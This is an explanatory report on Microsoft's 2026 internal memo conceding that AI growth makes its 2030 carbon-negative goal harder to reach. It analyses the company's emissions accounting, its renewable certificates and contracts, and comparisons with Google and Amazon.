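# Microsoft's 2026 admission that AI growth makes its climate targets harder to meet

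## What Microsoft admitted and what it had promised

Microsoft is one of the world's largest operators of data centers, which house the servers that run cloud computing and artificial intelligence. In January 2020 it announced a goal of being "carbon negative" by 2030, meaning that it would remove more carbon dioxide from the air in a year than it and its suppliers emit. In late August 2026 Noelle Walsh, the executive in charge of its data centers, told employees in a memo that AI was making the company's emissions commitments harder to achieve. News reports paired this with a promise by Microsoft to stop seeking property tax breaks from the places where it builds. Much of the evidence on the climate promise comes from Microsoft's own annual accounts, which need careful reading.

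### The memo

Walsh is president of Cloud Operations and Innovation, the division that designs, builds and runs all Microsoft's data centers. Walsh previously spent nearly three decades at Dow Chemical, according to a profile in the trade publication Capacity. On a company web page, Microsoft quotes Walsh as saying it has over 500 data centers in 34 countries. Walsh also wrote the Datacenter Community Pledge, an early set of promises to the towns around those data centers, which Microsoft published under Walsh's name in June 2024. The concession therefore came from the head of the division that orders the concrete, servers and electricity, rather than from the sustainability staff who usually speak about climate targets.

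Employees had been asking about the data centers' energy use, water use, emissions and effects on nearby communities. Bloomberg obtained Walsh's reply and reported on it on August 28, the date given in IT之家's *微软试图安抚内部员工* (2026), a Chinese summary published the next day. According to Bloomberg's story, which NDTV Profit carried, Walsh acknowledged that AI was making it harder to meet earlier emissions commitments.

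Those words are Bloomberg's paraphrase. The story's direct quotes are about how data centers should be built and who should bear their costs, so the exact wording of the admission is unknown. In the story, Walsh does not say that Microsoft would miss or drop its 2030 goal. Microsoft declined to comment beyond the memo, and neither the memo's full text nor a later reply from the company appears to have been published. Microsoft customers have been signing ClimateAction.Tech's *Open Letter To Microsoft* (2026) since November 1, and the organizers plan to send it in the first week of January 2027. It has only 33 signatures so far, 18 of them from organizations, and there is no evidence that the memo prompted it.

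In the company's defence, Walsh said its water-use effectiveness, a measure of how much water a data center needs for the computing it does, had improved by almost 90% since its first generation of data centers. Walsh also said Microsoft had agreements to add up to 40 gigawatts of renewable power worldwide, and that more than 90% of the hardware it retires from data centers is reused or recycled.

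All three figures could be accurate without contradicting Walsh's concession, because none of them measures total emissions. The water and hardware figures are rates, which can improve even as the totals grow. The 40 gigawatts figure counts power under contract, not power delivered.

The memo went out amid a wider fight over data centers. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, together worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to the research group Data Center Watch, which Bloomberg cited. Concern within Microsoft had begun earlier, among both employees and managers. A worker-led group called the Sustainability Connected Community had grown to nearly 10,000 employees by late 2023, Grist reported. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, teams at the Redmond headquarters were holding regular "triage" meetings, according to The Star's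 *Big tech’s climate strategists feeling strain of AI power needs* (2025), another syndicated Bloomberg story. They had to work out where the company would find gigawatts of extra electricity and how it could still make progress toward its carbon goal. Brian Janous, Microsoft's vice president of energy until August 2023, recalled the discussions as "interesting and terrifying all at the same time".

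### What was already public

Microsoft made the tax pledge in January, as Bloomberg's story noted, more than seven months before Walsh wrote to employees. Someone who read only the headlines could easily mistake the pledge and the admission for a single announcement. The pledge is part of a plan called Community-First AI Infrastructure, which Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, set out on January 13, 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft details plan to prevent its data centers from straining power, water* (2026) covered the plan the same day.

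Microsoft had already acknowledged the strain on its climate goals. On July 9, seven weeks before the memo became public, it published its yearly sustainability report, with a foreword by Smith and Melanie Nakagawa, the chief sustainability officer. In *Responsibly building the AI future*, Smith and Nakagawa (2026) wrote that AI infrastructure was driving up demand for energy, water, land and materials, and that sustainability solutions were "not scaling fast enough to meet demand". They disclosed that total emissions had risen 25% in a year, but insisted that the company was not lowering its ambition.

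Walsh, according to the paraphrase, attributed the difficulty to AI, while the foreword emphasized the slow supply of clean power and materials. Both describe the same gap between demand and supply. In July, a reporter asked Nakagawa whether Microsoft was still on track to be carbon negative by 2030. Nakagawa declined to reaffirm the goal directly and spoke of the challenge facing the whole industry, according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026). In a separate statement, after reports that executives were discussing a retreat from a tougher clean-power target, Nakagawa told GeekWire that any adjustments were "not a change in our long-term ambition". That assurance does not answer the question about 2030, because Microsoft could keep its long-term ambition and still miss the deadline.

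### The accounting terms

Microsoft states its climate goals in carbon accounting terms. The accounting rules come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a standard that the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development publish and that most large companies follow. Larch Hosting, a company invented here to explain the rules, owns one small data center and rents out computing time.

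Larch keeps diesel generators for power cuts, and in a year they emit 100 metric tons of carbon dioxide. Emissions from a company's own fuel and equipment are its **Scope 1**. Larch also buys 10,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. It burns nothing to get that power, but power plants elsewhere do, and emissions from the electricity and heat a company buys are its **Scope 2**. **Scope 3** is everything else in the supply chain and in the life of the company's products. For Larch that means making the servers, pouring the concrete, moving it all to the site, and the staff's commuting and flights, for a total of 6,000 tons. (Other greenhouse gases, such as methane, enter these accounts as the amount of carbon dioxide that would warm the planet equally.)

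Scope 2 has two counting methods, which can give very different results. The **location-based** method uses the average mix of the grid that supplies the company. If Larch's grid emits 0.4 tons for each megawatt-hour, its Scope 2 is 10,000 × 0.4 = 4,000 tons. The **market-based** method is based on the power the company has contracted for. For each megawatt-hour it generates, a wind farm can issue an **energy certificate** as tradable proof, and whoever holds the certificate may count a megawatt-hour of their own use as emitting nothing. Microsoft calls these energy attribute certificates (EACs); in the United States they are usually called renewable energy certificates (RECs). Suppose Larch buys 10,000 of them from a wind farm that opened ten years ago.

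| Larch's emissions (metric tons) | Location-based | Market-based, with 10,000 certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Scope 2 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Scope 3 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Total | 10,100 | 6,100 |

Larch has cut its total by two fifths on paper, but its servers draw the same current from the same grid as before, and the old wind farm would have run anyway. Certificates bought separately from the power itself, as Larch's were, are **unbundled**. Buying them from a plant that already runs and would keep running without the money is not **additional**, because it adds no new clean power.

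Larch could instead sign a **power purchase agreement**, a promise to buy the output of a particular wind farm for, say, 15 years, often made before construction starts. The developer can borrow from a bank against the promised income. Once the turbines run, Larch receives their certificates and its market-based Scope 2 falls to zero, as it did before, but now the grid has a wind farm it might otherwise have lacked. Because the market-based total is the same in both cases, a reader also needs to know which kind of purchase Larch made.

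If Larch stops buying the old wind farm's certificates two years before its new wind farm is ready, its market-based Scope 2 emissions rise from zero to 4,000 tons, even though it uses no more electricity. Microsoft made a similar change in February 2025.

### The goals of 2020

Microsoft's *Data Fact Sheet* (2026), a set of tables accompanying the sustainability report, now contains the exact wording of the two goals, one for 2030 and one for 2050. Microsoft measures progress toward both from a 2020 baseline.

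To be carbon negative by 2030, Microsoft plans to do three things:

- reduce Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2 emissions to near zero, through energy efficiency, cleaner operations and "100% direct renewable electricity by 2025";
- reduce Scope 3 emissions by more than half;
- remove the remaining emissions across all scopes.

Microsoft counts renewable electricity as "direct" if it comes from the company's own generation, from power purchase agreements and similar long-term contracts, or from the renewable share of the ordinary grid. Short-term certificate purchases don't count. Carbon removal means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it, for example in forests or underground. Removing only the remaining emissions would bring the company's net emissions to zero. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) states the stricter goal of removing more carbon than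 the company emits.

In 2020, the baseline year, Microsoft's Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2 emissions together came to about 574,000 metric tons. By the location-based method, its electricity alone accounted for 4.3 million. Contracts and certificates had already removed most of Scope 2 from the market-based total, so the plan's "near zero" target was within reach on paper as long as Microsoft's purchases kept up with its growing electricity use.

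Scope 3 emissions were 12.3 million tons in 2020, about 95% of Microsoft's total. Cutting them by more than half would bring them below roughly 6.2 million. The 2020 figure follows what Microsoft calls management's criteria, its own rules for counting three Scope 3 categories (freight, business travel and customers' use of its devices). If Microsoft only just met the first two parts of its plan, it would still have to remove more than 6 million tons in the target year.

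AI growth makes the Scope 3 target harder to reach because the target is an amount of emissions, not a rate. Take Larch again, with the same goal and a baseline of 6,000 tons. Its limit is 3,000 tons. If demand for AI leads it to buy twice as many servers and twice as much concrete, and its suppliers change nothing, its Scope 3 emissions rise to 12,000 tons. It must then cut the emissions behind each purchase by more than three quarters, rather than by half. A fast-growing company can therefore become steadily more efficient and still move further from this kind of target every year.

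By 2050, Microsoft aims to remove an amount of carbon dioxide equal to all it has emitted since its founding in 1975, "either directly or by our electricity consumption". This covers past Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions but not those from the supply chain, which was by far the largest part of the footprint in 2020. The wording also leaves unclear whether past electricity emissions are counted by the location-based or the market-based method. On the 2020 figures, the location-based method makes the amount to remove more than nine times as large.

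### Which year "2025" is

Coverage of the memo put the 25% rise in "2025", but Microsoft reports by fiscal year, and fiscal year 2025 (FY25) ran from July 1, 2024 to June 30, 2025. In late August 2026, the newest public emissions figures therefore covered a period that had begun nearly 26 months earlier and ended almost 14 months earlier. If Microsoft keeps to its July schedule, it will publish emissions for FY26, which ended on June 30, 2026, in the summer of 2027.

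Target years in the *Data Fact Sheet* are also fiscal years unless the document states otherwise. The year in which Microsoft has to be carbon negative therefore runs from July 1, 2029, to June 30, 2030, and starts less than three years after Walsh's memo.

There are two more reasons to be cautious about small year-to-year differences in the tables. Microsoft recalculates earlier years when its methods improve or when it takes over another company, as it did after buying the game publisher Activision Blizzard King, so the 2020 baseline may differ between editions. And the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche gave limited assurance, and only on the FY25 figures. It checked some calculations and records and found no need for material changes, which is much less thorough than a full examination, and it expressed no conclusion on earlier years or on progress toward the goals. Neither is much reason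 to doubt the direction of the totals, since Microsoft published them even though they reflect badly on it.

This report starts by checking those totals and how much of the 25% rise came from growth and how much from a change in certificate buying. It then covers electricity, matched annually and then hourly, before turning to construction and hardware, and the carbon removal meant to cover remaining emissions. After that, it covers the local promises on property tax, water and power bills.

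## How to read the 25% rise in emissions

Microsoft's emissions rose from about 16 million metric tons in FY24 to 20 million in FY25. The company attributed the rise to building data centers and pausing its purchases of some renewable energy credits, according to *Microsoft’s emissions surged 25% in 2025 during data center boom* (Day, 2026). The construction put more carbon dioxide into the air, while the pause changed only how Microsoft counts its electricity. Readers can largely separate the two effects using the tables in Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026).

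### Which total to use

The fact sheet begins with two emissions tables that give different totals. One follows the Greenhouse Gas Protocol throughout. The 25% rise comes from the other, which applies management's criteria to three Scope 3 categories.

| Total emissions (million metric tons) | FY20 | FY24 | FY25 | Rise since FY24 | Rise since FY20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse Gas Protocol | 13.061 | 16.693 | 21.121 | 27% | 62% |
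| Management's criteria | 12.881 | 16.215 | 20.290 | 25% | 58% |

Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions are the same in both tables. The FY25 totals differ by 831,000 tons, and customers' use of devices accounts for 714,000 of that. Under the protocol, Microsoft estimates how much electricity the Xbox consoles and Surface computers it sold that year will use over their lifetimes. Under its own criteria, it uses data sent back by devices to estimate how much electricity all those still in use consumed that year, then deducts renewable power it has bought to cover them. For freight and flights, it also deducts certificates for lower-carbon aviation and marine fuel, which work much like energy certificates.

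Counting a single year's use is a reasonable alternative to forecasting a console's lifetime. The deductions are a separate choice that lowers the total. Management's criteria are the right ones for checking the 2030 goal, because Microsoft used them to define it. The protocol's table is safer for comparisons with other companies. The figures below follow management's criteria except where the text names the protocol.

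### Where the extra tons came from

The total rose by 4.075 million tons in a year, and most of the increase was in Scope 2.

| Million metric tons | FY24 | FY25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | 0.144 | 0.171 | +0.027 |
| Scope 2, market-based | 0.259 | 2.707 | +2.448 |
| Scope 3, management's criteria | 15.812 | 17.412 | +1.600 |
| Total | 16.215 | 20.290 | +4.075 |

Purchased electricity made up less than 2% of Microsoft's emissions in FY24, yet it accounts for 60% of the rise. Emissions from purchased electricity grew 945%, which Axios highlighted as the most striking number in the report. That number is correct, but it is so large mainly because certificates had brought these emissions close to zero in FY24.

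Microsoft bought these unbundled certificates under short-term agreements. It ended the program in February 2025, more than halfway through FY25, saying that such purchases add no new clean power. It left the certificates out of its accounts for all of FY25 but kept them in for FY24, so the 25% rise compares two years that were counted differently.

Microsoft has not published an FY24 total without the certificates, but it can be roughly estimated. In FY24, 78% of Microsoft's electricity came from sources it counts as direct, so short-term certificates must have covered at least the other 22%. At the average emissions of the grids Microsoft uses, generating that much electricity emits about 2.2 million tons, which is most of the 2.448 million increase. The actual figure could be higher or lower, because the certificates may have covered electricity from grids that are dirtier or cleaner than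 average.

The regional figures suggest that Microsoft's electricity became dirtier. Asia accounts for about three quarters of the Scope 2 increase. Market-based emissions there rose from 0.23 million to 2.05 million tons. Most of the rest of the increase was in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In North America, where Microsoft uses more than half its electricity, market-based emissions were little more than 1,000 tons in both years.

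Smith and Nakagawa wrote in their foreword that Microsoft was "pausing" its use of the certificates, while the fact sheet calls the program "discontinued". If it is only a pause, buying certificates again could later cut Microsoft's reported emissions by millions of tons without any change at its data centers.

Microsoft does not publish the alternative totals in the next table. They come from simple arithmetic on its figures.

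| Total emissions (million metric tons) | FY24 | FY25 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Microsoft reports it | 16.2 | 20.3 | 25% |
| With market-based Scope 2 held at its FY24 level | 16.2 | 17.8 | 10% |
| With location-based Scope 2 | 25.9 | 29.6 | 14% |
| With location-based Scope 2 and no renewable credit for devices | 25.9 | 30.6 | 18% |

The 25% is the right figure for checking the carbon negative promise, because the reported total is the amount Microsoft has to cut or remove. The 10% is roughly the rise Microsoft would have reported if it had kept buying enough certificates to hold Scope 2 steady. It understates physical growth because it leaves out the extra electricity.

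The 14% figure includes that electricity. It is calculated without the contracts and certificates for Microsoft's own electricity in either year, so Microsoft's decision to drop some of them doesn't affect it. On this basis, Scope 2 emissions rose 21%, from 9.96 million to 12.03 million tons. The drawback is that Microsoft gets no credit for wind and solar farms that its money helped build.

The last row corrects for an accounting change that instead made the rise look smaller. In FY25 Microsoft deducted renewable power from the emissions of its customers' Xbox and Surface devices, which it had not done in FY23 or FY24. Before the deduction, the devices' emissions were 1,845,000 tons, slightly less than the year before. The deduction lowered them to 826,000 tons, which took about 1 million tons off Scope 3. Without it, the headline rise would have been 31%.

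Microsoft had used this method before, making a similar deduction of 874,000 tons in FY22. But a credit that appears only in some years makes the trend harder to read. The foreword explains the certificate decision, which raised the total, but does not mention the device credit that lowered it.

A calculation that excludes renewable contracts for Microsoft's servers should also exclude them for its customers' consoles. Excluding both gives a rise of 18%, which is probably the closest of these figures to the growth in physical emissions. This figure still reflects some contracts, because Microsoft also applies them when it estimates the emissions from producing and delivering power plant fuel.

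### Comparing with 2020 and with revenue

Emissions in FY25 were about 58% above the 2020 baseline. More than half of that increase came in FY25 alone, partly because of the certificates.

The 25% rise is hard to compare with older figures measured against 2020. Microsoft's *2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025) put total emissions 23.4% above the 2020 baseline, but that growth took four years, while the 25% rise took one. The underlying figures have also changed since then, as a comparison with Microsoft's *2025 Environmental Sustainability Report Data Fact Sheet* (2025) shows.

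| Total emissions (million metric tons) | FY20 | FY24 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published in 2025 | 12.042 | 14.857 | 23.4% |
| As restated in 2026 | 12.881 | 16.215 | 25.9% |

Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions are the same in both editions, so all the revisions are in Scope 3. Microsoft added the supply chain of Activision Blizzard King, updated the emissions rates it uses for suppliers, and adopted a more detailed method for calculating freight emissions. The new freight method and other updates raised the FY24 estimate for incoming transport from 419,000 to 665,000 tons.

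Revisions like these are normal and probably improve the estimates, but comparing figures from different editions is misleading. Comparing the new FY25 total with the old FY24 total gives a rise of 37% instead of 25%, and comparing it with the old baseline gives 68% instead of 58%. Both years in any comparison should come from the same fact sheet.

Microsoft also reports emissions relative to revenue, using the protocol's total. It emitted 75.0 tons per $1 million of revenue in FY25, up from 68.1. The rate had fallen every year since FY20, when it was 91.3, so the increase looks like a sign that growth has become more carbon-intensive.

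The certificates explain most of it. If market-based Scope 2 had stayed at its FY24 level, the rate would have kept falling, to about 66 tons. With location-based Scope 2, the rate would have been nearly flat, at about 108 tons in both years, because physical emissions and revenue grew at about the same pace. That does little to meet the 2030 goal, which is set in total tons rather than tons per dollar.

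### How much of the rise is due to AI

According to Bloomberg's paraphrase, Walsh blamed AI in a memo for making the commitments harder to meet. In its report, Microsoft attributes the rise to "the expansion of our datacenter infrastructure" and, in a chart caption, to "rapid cloud growth". Axios attributed it to digital infrastructure, "especially AI". None of the three gives a figure for AI's share of the rise.

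Microsoft's electricity use rose 24% in FY25, from 29.8 million to 37.0 million megawatt-hours. The similarity to the 25% rise in emissions is mostly a coincidence, since so much of the emissions figure comes from dropping certificates, and it does not show that AI's demand for power caused both increases.

Electricity use was also growing quickly before the AI boom.

| Fiscal year | Electricity used (million megawatt-hours) | Growth on previous year |
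|---|---|---|
| FY20 | 10.8 | – |
| FY21 | 13.6 | 26% |
| FY22 | 18.2 | 33% |
| FY23 | 23.6 | 30% |
| FY24 | 29.8 | 27% |
| FY25 | 37.0 | 24% |

Microsoft's electricity use grew by the smallest percentage of the five years in FY25 and by the largest in FY22, which ended five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. These percentages alone don't show when generative AI arrived. But Microsoft added 7.2 million megawatt-hours in FY25, compared with 2.9 million in FY21, and a company that has already more than tripled its electricity use needs a large new source of demand to keep growing at such rates. AI is the obvious candidate, though the figures don't rule out that ordinary cloud computing would have supplied much of that growth anyway.

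The site-by-site figures don't show how much of the rise came from AI either. Trellis' *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap* notes that Microsoft first published electricity use by location in 2026, so there is no earlier year to compare. The list covers only data centers that Microsoft owns, and S&P Global (2026) calculates that these used about 43% of the company's electricity. Microsoft leases a growing amount of capacity from other companies, and it does not disclose which sites, owned or leased, run AI.

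The Scope 3 figures have the same limitation. Emissions from capital goods, the category that includes servers, grew by more than the net rise in Scope 3, but Microsoft does not separate AI servers from the rest.

Walsh's claim that AI is making the targets harder to reach is therefore reasonable to believe, but it is impossible to say how many of the 4.075 million tons AI caused. Even a high estimate should exclude the roughly 2 million tons that came from the certificates, because they resulted from an accounting decision Microsoft could have made in any year. To settle the question, the company would have to publish the electricity use and hardware emissions of its AI servers separately.

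### The estimate of 34 million tons

In its sustainability report, Microsoft charts its reported emissions beside a higher line, which reaches 34 million tons in FY25. The higher line shows Microsoft's estimate of what it would have emitted without four kinds of action: buying carbon-free electricity, buying certificates for lower-carbon aviation and marine fuel, making Xbox consoles more efficient, and cutting emissions in the Surface supply chain.

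The chart's figure of 20 million tons is emissions before any carbon removal, and its figure of 34 million tons is the output of a model. Quartz (2026) misread the 34 million as Microsoft's gross emissions and the 20 million as the net figure after carbon removal credits, which would mean that Microsoft had removed 14 million tons in a single year.

Most of the gap between the lines appears to come from counting electricity by contract. In FY25, location-based Scope 2 emissions were 9.3 million tons higher than market-based Scope 2 emissions, about two thirds of the gap. The renewable credit for devices accounts for another million tons. Microsoft has not published its own breakdown, but by this reconstruction, everything else, including the work on consoles and Surface computers, makes up at most a quarter of the gap.

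The share of the 14 million tons that Microsoft actually avoided therefore depends mainly on whether its contracts were additional. For FY24 and earlier, the gap also includes the short-term certificates, which Microsoft now calls non-additional.

An endnote fairly describes the estimate as "directional in nature" and not part of the company's emissions inventory. The model's higher line is still useful because it leaves out renewable purchases in every year, so the certificate decision does not distort it. That line rises from 29 million to 34 million tons in FY25, or about 17%, consistent with the 18% calculated above.

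Google gives a similar but larger estimate in its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026), where it says it avoided more than 58 million tons in 2025. Its definition covers actions it took "as part of normal operations" as well as those it took for the climate, so the total can include efficiency gains that a company with large power bills might have pursued anyway. Such estimates depend heavily on what a company assumes it would otherwise have done, so they are a poor basis for ranking companies.

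### Google and Amazon

Microsoft's two largest cloud rivals also reported steep rises in their latest accounts.

| Company | Period | Total emissions | Emissions from purchased electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | July 2024 to June 2025 | +25% | +945% |
| Google | Calendar year 2025 | +18% | −3% |
| Amazon | Calendar year 2025 | +16% | +34% |

Google's rise in emissions was the largest it has reported in a year, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Its electricity demand grew by 37%, much faster than Microsoft's, yet its emissions from electricity fell slightly because it had contracted for so much clean power. The overall increase came largely from manufacturing AI hardware, including chips and servers. Google's Scope 3 emissions, which make up four fifths of its total, rose 25%, ESG Dive reported.

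Amazon emitted 80.85 million tons in 2025, up from 69.55 million. Supply Chain Dive's breakdown shows Scope 1 emissions up only 2%, Scope 2 up 34% and Scope 3 up 20%. In *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says*, McDonnell (2026) reports that Amazon's sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, blamed data center construction and expected the footprint to keep growing for years. But Amazon's total also includes emissions from its warehouses and delivery fleets, which dilute the effect of its data centers.

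Microsoft has the largest headline rise of the three companies, and the certificates are a large part of the reason. If its Scope 2 emissions had stayed level, its total would have risen by about 10%, the smallest rise of the three. With location-based Scope 2 and no credit for devices, its rise would be 18%, the same as Google's headline figure, though Google's figure still includes the benefit of its contracts.

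Dropping the certificates has also made Microsoft's accounts look more like Google's. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 15.1 million tons of location-based Scope 2 emissions and 2.8 million tons of market-based emissions for 2025. Microsoft reported 12.0 million location-based and 2.7 million market-based for FY25. Its market-based figure a year earlier was 0.26 million.

The companies' reporting periods also differ. Google's and Amazon's end six months after Microsoft's, so their figures include construction from the second half of 2025, which Microsoft will cover in its next report. The comparison is good enough to show that all three companies' emissions are growing by more than 10% a year while they build for AI, but not which company is managing that growth best.

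### What Deloitte's review covers

Deloitte reviewed only one of the two numbers behind the 25% rise, the FY25 total of 20.290 million tons. It gave limited assurance, which stops short of an opinion that the figure is right. Deloitte had also reviewed the original FY24 total of 14.857 million, but Microsoft states that the firm gives no assurance on later revisions. The restated FY24 total of 16.215 million and the restated 2020 baseline have therefore had no outside review. Deloitte's review also excluded the 34 million estimate and the electricity figures for individual sites.

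Deloitte also checked the figures against rules that Microsoft had chosen. In its letter, Deloitte said it saw nothing to suggest that Microsoft had misapplied the rule for deducting renewable power from customers' devices, but it did not say whether the rule is a good one. It added that other acceptable methods might have produced materially different amounts.

That warning matters most for Scope 3, where Microsoft has to estimate emissions from other companies' factories. For many purchases, it multiplies the amount it spent by the supplier's emissions per dollar of revenue. Where it has no supplier data, it uses industry averages from British government tables dated 2014, adjusted for inflation and exchange rates. With either method, a supplier that raises its prices can appear to emit more even if nothing in its factory has changed. Microsoft acknowledges the problem and has begun to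 replace spending with hours worked or similar measures for some services. For servers, it now bases its estimates on their materials and design.

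## Checking the claim of 100% renewable electricity

Microsoft reported that it matched 100% of its FY25 electricity with renewable energy, but it also reported 2.7 million tons of market-based Scope 2 emissions for that year, more than ten times the previous year's figure. Both figures follow from Microsoft's published rules, even though the market-based method treats contracted renewable power as emitting nothing. Microsoft adds up renewable power worldwide to calculate the 100% match, but counts it separately in each market to calculate Scope 2 emissions.

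### How both figures can be right

Microsoft's claim rests on annual matching, which means buying as much renewable power over a year as the company uses, regardless of when that power is generated. Microsoft calculates the percentage by dividing its "direct" renewable electricity for the year by its total use. Long-term contracts and its own generation supplied 34.5 million of the 37.0 million megawatt-hours it used in FY25, or 93%. The fact sheet gives no figure for the rest, the renewable share of ordinary grid electricity, but by subtraction it must be about 2.5 million megawatt-hours.

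Microsoft claims a grid's renewable share only where a utility or government has already used up the certificates on behalf of all customers, or where nobody sells renewable claims separately. Where it has no data, it claims nothing. These limits reduce the risk that two customers will claim the same megawatt-hour. They don't make the power additional, and Microsoft's own criteria describe this share as "outside of the control or influence of Microsoft".

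To calculate its Scope 2 emissions, Microsoft matches its renewable contracts to its electricity use within each market, so a surplus in one market can't offset a shortage in another. It assigns uncovered electricity the average emissions rate of the local grid or, in Europe, a "residual" rate for the power left after other buyers have claimed their renewables.

Suppose Larch, the invented hosting company, opens a second data center in Asia, and each site uses 10,000 megawatt-hours a year. Larch contracts for 15,000 megawatt-hours of wind power at home but finds only 5,000 of solar power in Asia. It can report a 100% match because it bought as much renewable electricity as it used, 20,000 megawatt-hours. But the solar power covers only half of the Asian site's use, and the spare wind power at home can't count toward the rest. If the Asian grid emits 0.6 tons per megawatt-hour, Larch must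 report 5,000 × 0.6 = 3,000 tons.

Microsoft doesn't publish its surpluses and shortages by market, but its totals imply the same pattern. If the 2.5 million megawatt-hours without a contract had produced all 2.7 million tons of emissions, each megawatt-hour would have emitted 1.09 tons. That is about the rate of a coal-fired power plant and nearly twice the average for the Asian grids Microsoft uses. Microsoft must therefore have lacked contracts for more than 2.5 million megawatt-hours in some markets, with surplus contracts in others offsetting part of that shortage in the global total.

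The FY24 figures support this inference. Microsoft's contracts and certificates that year matched its electricity use to the megawatt-hour, yet it still reported 259,000 tons of market-based Scope 2 emissions, 90% of them in Asia.

### The shortfall by region

The regional figures show where the contracts fall short. The last column, calculated from the fact sheet, roughly estimates how much of each region's electricity the contracts did not cover.

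| Region, FY25 | Share of electricity | Location-based Scope 2 (tons) | Market-based Scope 2 (tons) | Market-based as share of location-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 15% | 3,140,476 | 2,048,573 | 65% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 27% | 2,535,347 | 623,832 | 25% |
| Latin America | 2% | 81,019 | 33,791 | 42% |
| North America | 56% | 6,273,714 | 1,232 | 0.02% |
| Total | 100% | 12,030,556 | 2,707,428 | 23% |

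Microsoft's operations in Asia used about 15% of its electricity and produced 76% of its market-based Scope 2 emissions. At the region's average grid emission rate, this implies that renewable contracts did not cover about 3.6 million of the 5.5 million megawatt-hours used there. The same calculation for all four regions gives a little over 6 million uncovered megawatt-hours, while the global sum shows a shortfall of only 2.5 million. The difference, nearly 4 million megawatt-hours, would be the spare contracts. This estimate is rough because each region contains both clean and dirty grids and Europe's residual rates differ from its averages.

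A year earlier, Microsoft's market-based emissions in Asia were only 9% of its location-based emissions there. Short-term certificates were evidently covering a shortage of long-term contracts in the region.

Such contracts are harder to get in parts of Asia. *A milestone achievement in our journey to carbon negative* (Nakagawa and Walsh, 2026) describes a Microsoft deal in Japan for only 25 megawatts as one of the first corporate power purchase agreements in the country's restructured market. Microsoft's sustainability report also lists better access to carbon-free electricity among its policy aims in South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Southeast Asia. Outsiders can't tell which grids cause the problem, because the Asia-Pacific sites on Microsoft's list of its own data centers account for only about 13% of the company's electricity use in the region, and the list has none in Japan or India.

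The two methods are furthest apart in North America, at 6.27 million tons and 1,232 tons. Current accounting rules let a company pool its contracts across the United States, so the second figure doesn't show that the region's data centers run on clean power. A solar farm in Texas can cover a data center in Virginia, even though most of Texas has its own grid. S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026) describes Microsoft's US solar capacity as heavily concentrated in Texas. The company's largest listed site by electricity use is in Boydton, Virginia.

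For people living near a data center, the location-based figure better reflects the power it draws. *The Green Mirage* (2024), a research paper on carbon accounting, points out that a buyer can claim to be 100% renewable while using the grid's ordinary mix.

### Why Microsoft stopped buying certificates

Scope 2 emissions jumped mainly because of the certificate decision, not because Microsoft lost contracts. In Microsoft's *Progress on the road to 2030* (2025), published that February, Nakagawa wrote that the company had "ceased purchasing non-additional, unbundled renewable energy certificates". Nakagawa said the money would go to longer-term investments in cutting emissions, removing carbon and buying clean electricity.

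The money came from a carbon fee that Microsoft has charged its business units since 2012. The fee is $100 a ton for travel, but Nakagawa would not disclose the other rates, the total the fee raises or the amount the decision would free up, according to Trellis' *Microsoft pivots as AI makes emissions cuts harder* (2025). Without those figures, nobody outside the company can check whether the savings have gone into new clean power.

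The decision also hurt Microsoft's public image. The company had described itself as carbon neutral since 2012, relying partly on these certificates, and Nakagawa acknowledged that it might no longer qualify. Google had stopped claiming carbon neutrality the previous summer.

Microsoft has used four words for the decision: "pausing" in the foreword, "discontinued" in the fact sheet, "ceased" in the 2025 announcement and "stopping" in the sustainability report's energy chapter. It probably means a permanent end, because the fact sheet also rules out counting the certificates "going forward", but Microsoft sets that rule itself and could change it.

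A footnote to Nakagawa and Walsh's announcement can be used to estimate how much short-term certificates lowered Microsoft's reported emissions. Nakagawa and Walsh credited new renewable contracts with reducing reported Scope 2 emissions by about 25 million tons from FY20 to FY25. They calculated this as the difference between the location-based and market-based totals, excluding short-term certificates. With the certificates included, the fact sheet's figures for those six years give a difference of 41 million tons. About 16 million tons, or nearly two fifths of the total difference, therefore came from certificates that Microsoft now considers non-additional.

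The remaining 25 million tons is also a difference between two accounting methods. Nobody measured how much the contracts reduced carbon dioxide emissions from power plants.

### Whether long-term contracts add clean power

Long-term contracts now cover more than 90% of the electricity in Microsoft's 100% renewable claim, so the claim's climate value depends on whether those contracts are additional, meaning that they lead to projects that would not otherwise be built. Few buyers can promise developers as much income as Microsoft, and Nakagawa and Walsh say the contracts are "generally for new projects" that could not succeed without the company's financial involvement.

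"Generally" allows exceptions, and Microsoft's reporting criteria don't require a project to be new. The criteria exclude unbundled certificates if the seller delivers them all within two years of signing. A longer deal for certificates from an old wind farm would apparently still count as direct. There is no evidence that Microsoft relies on such deals, but the company doesn't break down its contracts by plant age. Deloitte took these criteria as given in its review.

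Hawks Nest, a hydroelectric plant in West Virginia, shows how hard it can be to tell whether renewable power exists because Microsoft buys it. The plant is nearly 100 years old. Its owner, Brookfield, is modernizing it to raise its output, and Microsoft has a long-term contract for the power and expects the first deliveries in 2027, S&P Global reports. The extra output is new, but it is much harder to establish whether the plant would have kept running without Microsoft.

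A contract for a new plant may not be additional if another buyer would have signed it. Data center companies want so many projects that they are pushing up prices, and fewer companies have signed wind and solar contracts this year, according to John Powers, a former Schneider Electric vice president quoted in Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*. Some of Microsoft's contracts may therefore take projects that other companies would have financed. Higher prices should also encourage developers to build more, so the net effect of Microsoft's contracts is probably still positive, but the company publishes no estimate of what would have been built without them.

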